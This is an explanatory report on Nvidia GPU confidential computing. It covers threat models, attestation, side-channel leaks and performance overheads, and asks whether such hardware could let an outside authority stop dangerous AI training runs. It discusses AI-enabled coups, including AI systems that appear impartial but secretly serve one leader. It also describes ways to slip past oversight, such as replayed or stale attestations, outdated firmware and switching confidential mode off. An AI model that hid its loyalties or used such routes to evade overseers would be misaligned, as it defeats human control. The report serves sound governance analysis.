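# What GPU confidential computing protects, and what it would take for an outside party to refuse an AI run

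## Who is protected from whom

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on a machine that another party controls, without that party being able to read or alter the work. Ordinary encryption can protect data at rest, such as a hospital's patient records on a disk, and data in transit across a network. But a processor normally works on unencrypted data, so whoever administers the machine can read and copy it from memory while the program runs. Confidential computing protects data at this stage, which engineers call data in use.

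The standard definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the term as protecting data while a program is using them, by running the program inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Cloud companies describe the purpose similarly. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the aim as reducing the trust a customer must place in the cloud operator, or removing the operator's ability to reach the customer's code and data at all.

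### The parts and their names

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a space that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Unauthorized parties cannot read or change the data inside it, or change the code. Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, unauthorized parties can include other programs on the machine, its operating system, its administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Including the owner is a departure from older security designs, which generally treated a computer's owner as trustworthy and protected against everyone else.

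For AI work, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and one physical server can run many of them. The hypervisor is the program that creates them and divides the server's processors and memory among them. On an ordinary server, it can read whatever they hold. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from Nvidia, describes how the company extended this protection from the central processor to the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI.

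A few terms are needed to explain how someone far away could check that such protection is in place. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message with a private key; anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The root of trust is the part of a chip, with its built-in keys, that every later security check depends on. Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy during manufacture. The H100 checks its firmware for Nvidia's signature and will not run firmware without it.

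Attestation is a signed report from a device that identifies the device and its firmware and settings. The relying party is whoever receives the report and decides how to act on it. Its request includes a nonce, a random single-use number that the device must put in the report before signing, so that a cheat can't record a good report and send it again later.

### Four roles

The tenant is the customer whose code and data run on the machine. The operator runs the host machine, its hypervisor and its data center, while the chip owner possesses the chips and decides what they run. In a public cloud, one company is usually both operator and chip owner. The chip vendor designs the chip, builds in the keys and signs the firmware. An outside authority is a party that neither owns nor rents the chips but wants a say in how they are used, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a committee of governments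 that have little trust in one another.

The usual accounts of confidential computing are of little use to an outside party. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI lists the possible attackers in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): another tenant on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or somebody in its supply chain. All of them threaten the customer, and the list does not include a customer who uses the chips for something the rest of the world would like to prevent.

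The customer's protection is also incomplete. ANSSI judges confidential computing a useful extra layer of defense, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware and guard it physically. Buying the hardware solves the problem for a customer who fears the cloud company, but it makes matters worse for an outside authority that fears the customer, because it removes the one other firm that could have refused the work.

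A large AI developer that trains models in its own data center is tenant, operator and chip owner at once. It may still want confidential computing, for instance to keep a rogue employee from copying its models. But in this case the technology shuts out only the developer's own staff, other users of its machines and intruders. It gives nobody outside the firm any power over what the firm runs.

Regulators can currently intervene more easily when a developer uses a cloud provider than when it runs its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and graded each for feasibility. Cloud providers' power to suspend an account or restrict a customer's chips got the top grade, "currently deployable", because providers already use it. A government can also press a provider to use this power, but it doesn't extend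 to machines on a developer's own premises.

### Three questions to ask of any mechanism

Much confusion about "secure" AI chips comes from running separate powers together. It helps to ask of any mechanism:

- Whom does it keep from reading the work?
- Who can learn about the work?
- Who can stop it?

A party that can stop a job often cannot read its data. For example, a cloud company that rents out H100s in confidential mode can disconnect the GPU's power or cut the tenant's network access, interference that Nertney leaves outside what the H100 defends against. But the hypervisor cannot reach the encryption keys, which disappear when the virtual machine shuts down, so stopping the job does not reveal the tenant's data to the company.

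The same company can also see, without reading the tenant's data, how many chips the tenant is using and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much traffic passes between them. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals of this kind have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. However, nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.

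On a rented machine in confidential mode, then, the powers fall out roughly like this:

| Role | Can it read the work? | Can it learn about the work? | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own job |
| Operator and chip owner | No, short of a successful attack | Partly, from chip-hours, power and traffic | Yes |
| Chip vendor | No, if no copies of the chips' private keys survive | Only what an attestation reveals | Not job by job |
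| Outside authority | No | Only what someone else passes on | No |

GPU confidential computing mainly adds the "no" in the operator's row of this table. When a laboratory owns its chips, the top two rows describe the same party, which can do all three things. The outside authority's row does not change.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates mechanisms that would let governments or auditors see how a developer is building its models from mechanisms that would enforce a rule, such as a chip that computes only while it holds a license. The distinction matters because a proposal for reporting is easily mistaken for a proposal for control. A timely report may prompt a government to act, but the run continues in the meantime.

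### Why anyone wants the power to stop a run

Familiar reasons to want some control over very large AI runs include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another is that a company, an official or a faction that owns enough computing power might use AI to take power illegitimately, or to keep it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check on coups by replacing the people they depend on. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to turn up to work, and their refusal has often stopped coups. With AI that could replace these people, leaders could staff an army or a ministry with systems loyal to them alone, or build systems that look impartial but secretly serve one person. A handful of executives or officials could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone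 else had weaker ones.

Computing power matters most to the last of these. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch that the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched people operation for operation, the chips could therefore run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human workers, all controlled by whoever allocates the chips. Even the low end is the size of a large army, but without soldiers who might refuse orders. Matching people operation for operation is a large assumption, and Davidson and colleagues say explicitly that they mean systems far beyond those of April 2025.

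Davidson and colleagues mostly recommend institutional safeguards: independent boards, outside auditors, contracts that let both company and government veto especially dangerous projects, and more sign-offs for projects that use a lot of computing power. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing control. A lock in the chip is appealing because an executive cannot remove it just by issuing an order. Davidson and colleagues do not propose such a lock, but other researchers have. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would carry out a risky training run only after every required party had signed for it, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that permission could require signatures from a set number out of several governors.

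Ansari found no prototype of multiparty approval for training runs and rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility grades. It is also unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

The restriction would go on chips because data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a few companies make. O'Gara and colleagues cite a count in which high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips.

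*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the computation needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling, and that some dangerous work needs very little of it. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, which a gate on giant runs would not detect. This seems to me a strong objection to such a gate if the worry is a lone terrorist. It does not carry over unchanged to coups, which depend on being far ahead of everyone else and running a great many copies.

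A harder problem is that the danger comes from running models as much as from training them. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it used more computation to produce its answers. An authority that approved only training runs could not stop a faction that already had a finished model from running it on all its chips.

Whoever can stop a run could abuse that power. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup, so a switch controlled by one government could serve the people it should restrain. This risk has led to interest in requiring consent from several parties.

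### The claim to test

Confidential computing keeps the operator from reading a tenant's work. Its attestation feature helps remote parties learn what is running if someone sends them the report, but whoever owns the chips still decides whether to run it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's paper lists "authenticated launch" among the optional features of a TEE, under which some TEEs may refuse to start a process that lacks authorization. This could give an outside authority a veto if that authority decided which processes were acceptable and the owner had no way around the TEE. The owner of an H100 does have a way around it. Nertney explains that the hypervisor switches confidential mode on and off, and with the mode off the chip computes as any other H100 would.

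## Read the threat model of the H100 and Blackwell

A threat model states what a security feature protects, from whom, and which attacks it leaves out. Nvidia designed the H100's threat model for cloud customers who do not trust the operator. The model is easiest to understand by following a single session and noting who decides what at each stage. Nertney gives Nvidia's own account. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives an outside account, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University who ran an H100 in confidential mode and intercepted what passed between the chip and its software.

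### A confidential session from start to finish

The host first sets the H100 to one of three modes. CC-Off disables all the confidential computing features, and CC-On enables them all. CC-DevTools is the same as CC-On, except that it gives programmers access to the chip's performance counters (hardware tallies of what it is doing), which they need to find out why their code is slow.

The hypervisor can set the mode by sending a command over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the central processor. An administrator can also send the command through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard for managing the server remotely. The setting is stored in permanent memory attached to the GPU and takes effect only after a reset.

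The reset prevents anyone from using the switch to steal data. During the reset, a lock blocks all access to the GPU's memory, and the firmware wipes the memory and the chip's internal registers before anyone can use the GPU again. If a hypervisor turned the protection off in the middle of a job, the job would end and its data would be wiped from the GPU before the hypervisor could read it.

Next the chip starts its signed firmware in stages, with earlier pieces checking later ones. The tenant's confidential virtual machine then starts and loads the GPU driver, the program that passes the tenant's work to the GPU. This all requires a central processor that can run confidential virtual machines, such as a suitable AMD or Intel model.

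The driver and the GPU now use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret that stays hidden from the hypervisor, even though the hypervisor controls the path of every message between them. Each side generates a private number, computes a public number from it and sends the public one across. Each then combines its own private number with the other's public one to get the same secret, which an eavesdropper who has seen only the two public numbers cannot compute. The tenant also checks the GPU's attestation at this stage, before trusting the GPU with anything.

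Both sides derive their working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100, with 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk and six for each of two control processors. If the driver shuts down and loses its keys, the GPU will not open a new session without another reset and wipe.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read and write. The virtual machine encrypts data before putting it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it. The GPU returns results the same way.

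The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which hides the data and detects changes to it. The sender computes a tag, a short number that depends on the key and every bit of the message. If someone alters the message in the buffer, the tag the receiver computes won't match the sender's, and decryption fails. Each message also uses a fresh number, the initialization vector, so identical data look different every time. Each end keeps its own count of these numbers, so an attacker who records a valid message and sends it again gets an error because the receiver's count has moved on.

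The H100 computes on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory, so its raw computing speed is unaffected. It protects the data by restricting access to most of that memory, an area called the compute protected region. The host cannot read this region over PCIe. The GPU's computing units can use the region but cannot write outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data they move out of it.

In confidential mode, the H100 disables JTAG, a port that engineers use to debug chips. The management controller can still read basic information about the card's health, but nothing involving tenant data. The H100 also disables its performance counters in CC-On, because someone watching them could infer what the program was doing.

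### The processors that enforce this, and how anyone knows

Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of its security. Nvidia's diagrams name them but give little detail about what they do. Gu and colleagues worked out their functions by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers and loading modified libraries to observe the closed-source ones. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents, which use broad legal language and cover many possible designs.

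The first processor in the sequence, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts early and checks its own firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip security controller also checks the FSP's firmware. The driver then sends the FSP the firmware for the next processor, and the FSP verifies Nvidia's signature on it before letting it run.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU, manages its resources and takes commands from the driver. In confidential mode, it also handles the GPU's side of the key exchange.

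SEC2, the Secure Processor, appears to do the most sensitive jobs. It creates the protected memory region, puts the chip into confidential mode, wipes memory and produces the signed attestation report. It also checks and decrypts commands that arrive through the bounce buffer.

SEC2's role is uncertain. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's engineers said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestations, but Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues could not tell from outside the chip which processor does this work, and they suspect that Nvidia moved it from one to the other during development. They took the boot order (external controller if there is one, then FSP, GSP and SEC2) from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. The step in which the GSP starts SEC2 remains hidden inside the hardware. Driver code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after the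 H100's, SEC2 can start the GSP.

Gu and colleagues point out that the division of work between the two processors doesn't affect security, since a tenant has to trust both. That is fair for a tenant, who has already decided to trust Nvidia. It would be less satisfactory for rival governments that wanted to rely on the same processors to enforce an agreement, because they would need to know which part of the chip did the enforcing and how it could fail. Forum posts and patents would be weak evidence for that.

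### What Nvidia defends against and what it leaves out

Nertney sorts attacks into five kinds that the H100 should withstand and two that it doesn't have to. The examples below illustrate each kind.

| Attack | Example | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software attack | The hypervisor tries to read the GPU's protected memory | In scope |
| Basic physical attack | A technician fits a recording device between the GPU and its PCIe slot | In scope |
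| Software rollback | An administrator installs old firmware with a known flaw | In scope |
| Cryptographic attack | An eavesdropper looks for patterns in the encrypted traffic | In scope |
| Data rollback and replay | Someone records a valid message and sends it again later | In scope |
| Sophisticated physical attack | Someone opens the chip's package and probes the wiring inside | Out of scope |
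| Denial of service | The hypervisor cuts the tenant's network access or the GPU's power | Out of scope |

"In scope" means that Nvidia designed against the attack, which could still succeed. The GPU's protection also depends on the security of the confidential virtual machine, which has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection as well. Gu and colleagues cite several recent flaws in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, which the companies have to fix with firmware and microcode updates.

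Nvidia could leave the H100's memory unencrypted because the threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician has nowhere to attach an ordinary recording device. Reaching the memory means cutting into a dense, layered package, and Gu and colleagues judge that this carries a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. Leaving the memory unencrypted is reasonable in a rented data center, where the attacker wants one customer's data, which are there only while the job runs and would be lost if the chip were damaged. It is riskier when the attacker owns the chips and wants to break a lock on them, because he can practice on spares.

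Denial of service is out of scope because no circuit on a GPU can make the host supply power. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can mount such an attack "at will".

This exclusion means that stopping a confidential job is easy only for whoever controls the host, so it doesn't give an outside regulator a veto over dangerous AI work. A regulator in another country can't cut the host's power, and if the host belongs to the company whose work the regulator wants to stop, the company has the least reason to stop it.

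More fundamentally, neither Nvidia's list nor ANSSI's includes the failure that an outside authority fears, the chip's owner continuing to run it after the authority has refused permission. Nvidia is not at fault for this omission, because its customers never asked for such protection.

### Who controls the switch

The host can set the mode separately for each GPU in the machine. A tenant who rents an H100 and finds it in the wrong mode can decline to send any data, but cannot stop the owner from using the chip for something else.

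Running the chip in CC-Off has no drawback for the owner, because the debugging tools work and no bounce buffer slows down transfers. Something other than the H100 would therefore have to enforce a rule that dangerous training may run only in confidential mode.

Nvidia's engineers got the idea for GPU confidential computing from copy protection for films. Nvidia's GPUs already had a protected region of memory for the decoded frames of protected films. Only the display engine could take frames out and send them to the screen, and any other engine that had read from the region caused an error if it tried to write elsewhere. This restricts the GPU's owner for the benefit of an outsider, the film studio, but only in what the owner can do with the studio's film. An owner who never plays a protected film can compute whatever he likes. The H100 similarly protects particular data, and its owner decides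 whether to turn the protection on.

The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, whether confidential mode is on or off. This check does not control AI work, because it covers only the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The owner sends a training program to the chip afterwards, and that program needs no signature from Nvidia or anyone else.

### What the cloud company can no longer see

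Confidential mode also prevents the cloud company, the one outside party that could previously inspect a tenant's work, from doing so. On an ordinary GPU server, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. A cloud company that suspected a tenant of developing, say, a tool for attacking power grids could in principle inspect the memory and find the tenant's code, data and model, though its contracts or the law might forbid this. In CC-On mode, the company can still stop the job, but it can no longer inspect the memory to find out whether it should.

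Gu and colleagues measured how much confidential mode limits what the host can read from the GPU's control registers, which it reaches through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. They wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, and most of the rest returned errors. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero.

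The remaining 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, still returned something. The host needs some access to manage the card, but Nvidia does not publish what its registers do, so Gu and colleagues could not say whether any of the 1,042 reveals anything useful. They asked Nvidia to explain them.

They also traced six routes by which data or commands move between the virtual machine and the GPU, looking for anything that crossed unprotected.

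The clearest leak was in the queue that carries the driver's commands to the GSP. The contents of each command are encrypted, but the headers and the queue's bookkeeping are not. An attacker who controls the host can easily find the queue, even in a very large memory, because its address table begins with its own address. The attacker can step through memory a page at a time and look for a location that contains its own address. The attacker can then see when commands arrive and how many parts each has, which is enough to guess the type of a multi-part command with high accuracy. Changing the queue's pointers might also cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands.

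A second leak came from timing. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host can tell large transfers from small ones by timing them.

Memory wiping has two gaps. The driver signs its commands to wipe memory but does not encrypt them, so an attacker can read them but not change them. The signal that the wipe is complete has no protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. Gu and colleagues could not find out why Nvidia built it that way.

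The system that moves memory pages between the processor and the GPU exposed some queue pointers of the same kind. An attacker could try to point SEC2 at a forged list of commands, but SEC2 would reject it because it would lack a valid signature. The route for reporting memory errors revealed only that an error had occurred, which Gu and colleagues consider a low risk.

The sixth route matters most to a tenant, since it carries the model, the data and the program. The researchers could not finish testing it because the software responsible, the core of Nvidia's CUDA platform, is closed source. They could see the software fetching the right encryption keys, and they describe how it probably uses them, but they mark both the route's secrecy and its integrity as unknown.

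None of these findings lets a host read a tenant's model or data, and Gu and colleagues reported all of them to Nvidia. They come from one GPU in one server with AMD processors, running particular driver versions, and Nvidia may have closed some of the gaps since. Still, they suggest that a cloud company can learn the timing, size and kind of many operations in a confidential job, but little about their content.

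The leaks that are a risk to tenants could be useful to an authority that wants cloud companies to notice forbidden training, because the timing of commands and transfers might help a provider tell a training run from other work. Gu and colleagues did not test this. They recommend that Nvidia encrypt the headers and hide the timing differences, which is the right advice for protecting tenants but would leave providers with even less information for detecting training.

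### What Blackwell adds

The H100's confidential mode at first supported only one GPU per virtual machine. Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data within a server over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs. Nertney's 2023 white paper describes encrypted transfers between GPUs through unprotected regions of their memory. Nvidia later shipped a more limited mode for groups of H100s, called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between the GPUs themselves. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed.

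Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink, but the feature took some time to arrive. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025) listed confidential sessions on the B200, a Blackwell data-center chip, with a single GPU, and listed groups of eight only for the H100's generation. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had run eight B200s together in a confidential session with encrypted NVLink for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

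A further improvement would be to remove the bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a set of industry standards that let a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU into its trusted area. The GPU then reads and writes the machine's memory directly, and the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. The GPU, the central processor and any switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both still used the bounce buffer as of version 590 of Nvidia's driver. Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's machine still used the bounce buffer that summer.

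Accounts differ on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Nertney says the H100 does not. Asad and Grunseid describe data on Blackwell as encrypted "in GPU memory", but they studied speed and did not test any security property. They may only mean that the memory is fenced off from outside access. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must eventually be in plaintext in a GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. Anyone whose plans depend on encrypted memory would need Nvidia to confirm it for the exact chip. Memory encryption matters mainly for the physical attacks that Nvidia excluded from the H100's threat model.

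For the next generation, Rubin, Nvidia's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

These changes all make the tenant's secret safer or let a bigger job stay secret. Asad and Grunseid's experiment shows that Blackwell still leaves control with whoever runs the host. To measure the overhead of confidential mode, they ran the same work with it on and off. They switched the setting themselves, on their own host, and the GPUs did the work either way.

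### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

The performance overhead of confidential computing affects who will use it voluntarily. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead, but their design is careful. They used one server with eight B200s and Intel processors, and compared pairs of runs with the same disks, models and GPUs. The runs in each pair differed only in the GPU's confidential setting and whether the virtual machine was confidential. They also restarted the server before each measurement, because they had found that leftovers from earlier runs could make a 2% overhead look like 16%.

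The measurements cover training and serving, in which a finished model answers requests. The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word.

| Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving on four GPUs, long answers (2,048 tokens) | 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs, long answers (2,048 tokens) | 2.8–3.6% |
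| Serving on eight GPUs, short answers (256 tokens) | 14.4% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The serving figures are reductions in output per second, and the training figures are increases in time per step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.

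Almost all of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from the boundaries that data and commands have to cross. The arithmetic adds very little, because the GPU computes on unencrypted data in either mode. Each time the processor submits a piece of work to a B200, the submission takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. Generating one token can take nearly two hundred submissions, so these delays can add up.

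Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates a language model producing text and makes 181 submissions per step. Confidential mode made the program 2.41 times slower, but only 1.04 times slower when they bundled each step's submissions into one.

The 34–39% penalty on a single GPU has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. Moving the copy to a separate worker process let the GPU keep working during it and removed nearly all of the penalty. A company that tests confidential mode with unmodified software may therefore greatly overestimate the slowdown it has to accept.

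Better software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced the raw bandwidth between GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the chip did the copying, and made small messages about four times slower. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% for the joint operations in which all GPUs combine their results, but the bandwidth they report for the most common of these operations fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of nearly 16%.

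This explains why the overhead is small for long answers but not for short ones. The GPUs exchange a great deal of data when they process a request and very little as they generate each token of the reply, so a longer reply spreads the initial overhead over more work. Training has no such low-overhead phase because the GPUs must combine their results at every step.

Asad and Grunseid summarize the training overhead as 10–13%, which leaves out their 24% result for 8-bit numbers. They advise using 16-bit numbers instead. Most of their other figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points, but they repeated the main serving comparisons on four and eight GPUs five times per setting, so those are more reliable. Nvidia also reports "minimal performance overheads" from its own serving tests on Blackwell.

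The benchmark covers only one server, which is the most important gap for anyone thinking about very large training runs, because those runs spread over thousands of servers. Normally a network card can fetch data directly from a GPU's memory and send it to another machine. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to travel through the encrypted bounce buffers, from the GPU to the processor, across to the other machine's processor, and then to its GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain why this will be slower but did not measure the slowdown. The standards that remove the bounce buffer should eventually help, once both the GPU and the network card support them.

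A cloud customer serving a model with well-configured software loses only a few percent of performance in exchange for keeping the cloud company out, and many customers will probably accept that. A laboratory training a large model on its own chips has much less reason to, because it has no cloud company to keep out. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 100-day training run to 113 days, before counting the unmeasured slowdown from moving data between servers. If confidential mode is voluntary, owners have the strongest reason to leave it off for the largest runs.

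## Follow an attestation from request to verdict

A tenant who rents an H100 cannot inspect it in person, so the tenant's software requests a signed report from the GPU. A program compares the report with values published by Nvidia, and the tenant decides whether to trust the GPU with data. Nertney's white paper divides the procedure into 30 steps, many of them internal to Nvidia's servers.

The relying party is normally the tenant. It could also be someone to whom the tenant forwards the result, such as a regulator.

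### From nonce to verdict

The relying party's software first generates the nonce. The white paper requires at least 128 random bits, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* now specifies 32 bytes, or 256 bits. A nonce that long has too many possible values for anyone to prepare a matching report in advance. The software then passes the nonce to the GPU through the driver.

The GPU then collects its measurements. Each measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a longer piece of data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings, and a separate block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. A GPU has too many registers and too much changing memory to hash everything, so Nvidia measures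 selected registers that matter for security. Tampering with a part that Nvidia does not measure would not change the report.

The GPU signs the report, including the nonce, with its attestation key. It derives this key after each full reset by combining the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU then uses its permanent identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder.

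The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the attestation key and one for its own identity. The driver supplies the other three: a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself. A compromised driver could supply a false root and build a false chain under it, so the verifier (the program that checks the report) discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy of Nvidia's.

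The verifier checks Nvidia's online status service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia might revoke a certificate, publicly withdrawing trust in it, if a chip's key leaked. If the chain is sound, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one the relying party sent.

With each release of its driver or of the VBIOS (the startup firmware stored on the GPU card), Nvidia publishes a signed file of the hashes that a healthy GPU should report. The verifier then reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the two matching files, checks their signatures and revocation status, and compares their hashes with those in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

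The relying party can have Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service do all this checking. The service returns a token, a small file containing the results, an expiry time and Nvidia's signature. The relying party checks the signature and applies its own policy to the results.

Alternatively, the tenant can run a local verifier inside the confidential virtual machine. The tenant then doesn't rely on Nvidia's verdict, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the program still fetches reference hashes and revocation data from Nvidia. Intel offers a local verifier with the same dependence. For sites with no outside connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of the hashes and revocation data on the premises, though Nertney warns that local revocation data can become outdated. A government could therefore check GPUs itself, but it would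 still rely on Nvidia to define a healthy GPU.

### A good report, a stale one and an outdated one

*Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) shows the output of a successful attestation. The software finds one H100 with driver version 535.86.05 and VBIOS version 96.00.5e.00.01. The certificate chain is valid, Nvidia has revoked none of its certificates, the nonce matches and the signature is good. Both reference files pass their own checks, and the hashes in the report match them. The output ends by stating that the GPU attested successfully.

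However, the relying party writes the policy, so a claim that a machine "passed attestation" is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy required. The guide's first sample policy requires only that a GPU is present and that the software obtained a report from it, so a GPU with the wrong firmware hashes would pass. A fuller example lists 28 conditions, including matching hashes, and Nertney leaves the choice of policy to the developer.

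Suppose an attacker records Monday's good report and presents it on Tuesday, after installing different firmware. Tuesday's request has a new nonce, and the attacker cannot change the nonce in the old report without invalidating its signature. The nonces don't match, so Nvidia's service returns an error and no results.

The attacker could instead send Nvidia's service the old report together with the old nonce. The service stores each nonce for 24 hours after processing it and rejects a repeat for the same device. But each server instance keeps this record in its own memory, so a different instance might accept the pair. The relying party can still detect the replay by comparing the nonce in the token with the one it sent.

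A genuine report can also go stale, because it describes one moment. If a GPU passes at 9:00 and the host resets it into ordinary mode at 9:05, the tenant will notice because the reset destroys the session keys and ends the job. A regulator holding only the 9:00 token won't find out unless it sends a fresh nonce and somebody at the data center passes it to the GPU.

Outdated firmware is harder to catch than a replayed report. If the GPU runs a year-old VBIOS with a known flaw, the verifier selects the reference file for the version named in the report, so the old firmware is compared with its own hashes and passes. The match shows that the firmware is a genuine Nvidia release, but it may still be unsafe.

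Nvidia can deal with this by revoking the old reference file. Attestation then fails, and Nvidia tells the user to switch to a version it has not revoked. Attestation also fails for a version with no reference file. Until Nvidia revokes the old file, the relying party has to set a minimum version in its own policy. The deployment guide, for example, requires at least VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.00 for confidential mode on the H100.

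Healthy machines sometimes fail attestation too. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch at measurement 9. Google tells customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the machine does not help. A cloud customer loses a few minutes, but an inspector checking compliance with a treaty would have to decide whether the mismatch was a bug or an attempt to cheat.

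### What the report shows

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every item that the service or a local verifier can return. The items describe the device, its certificates, its firmware and the outcome of each check, but not the tenant's program.

| Question | Answer from GPU attestation |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Yes |
| Which model, and which individual chip? | Yes |
| Which firmware does it run? | Yes, with hashes to confirm it |
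| Which driver version is in use? | Yes, but not whether someone has altered the driver |
| Are the debugging features on? | Yes |
| Is it in full confidential mode? | Yes, through the measured settings |
| Which program is running on it? | No |
| What is the program for? | No |
| How long has it run, and how long will it continue? | No |
| What are the owner's other chips doing? | No |

Nvidia's guidance gives only indirect evidence about confidential mode. Nvidia says that the developer-tools mode can produce mismatched hashes, and advises users to restart the GPU in production mode. Its advice for users who cannot retrieve any report includes checking that confidential mode is on. A regulator may therefore receive no report from a chip in ordinary mode. But a missing report would be only weak evidence of ordinary mode, because an unloaded driver or a lost network connection can also prevent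 attestation.

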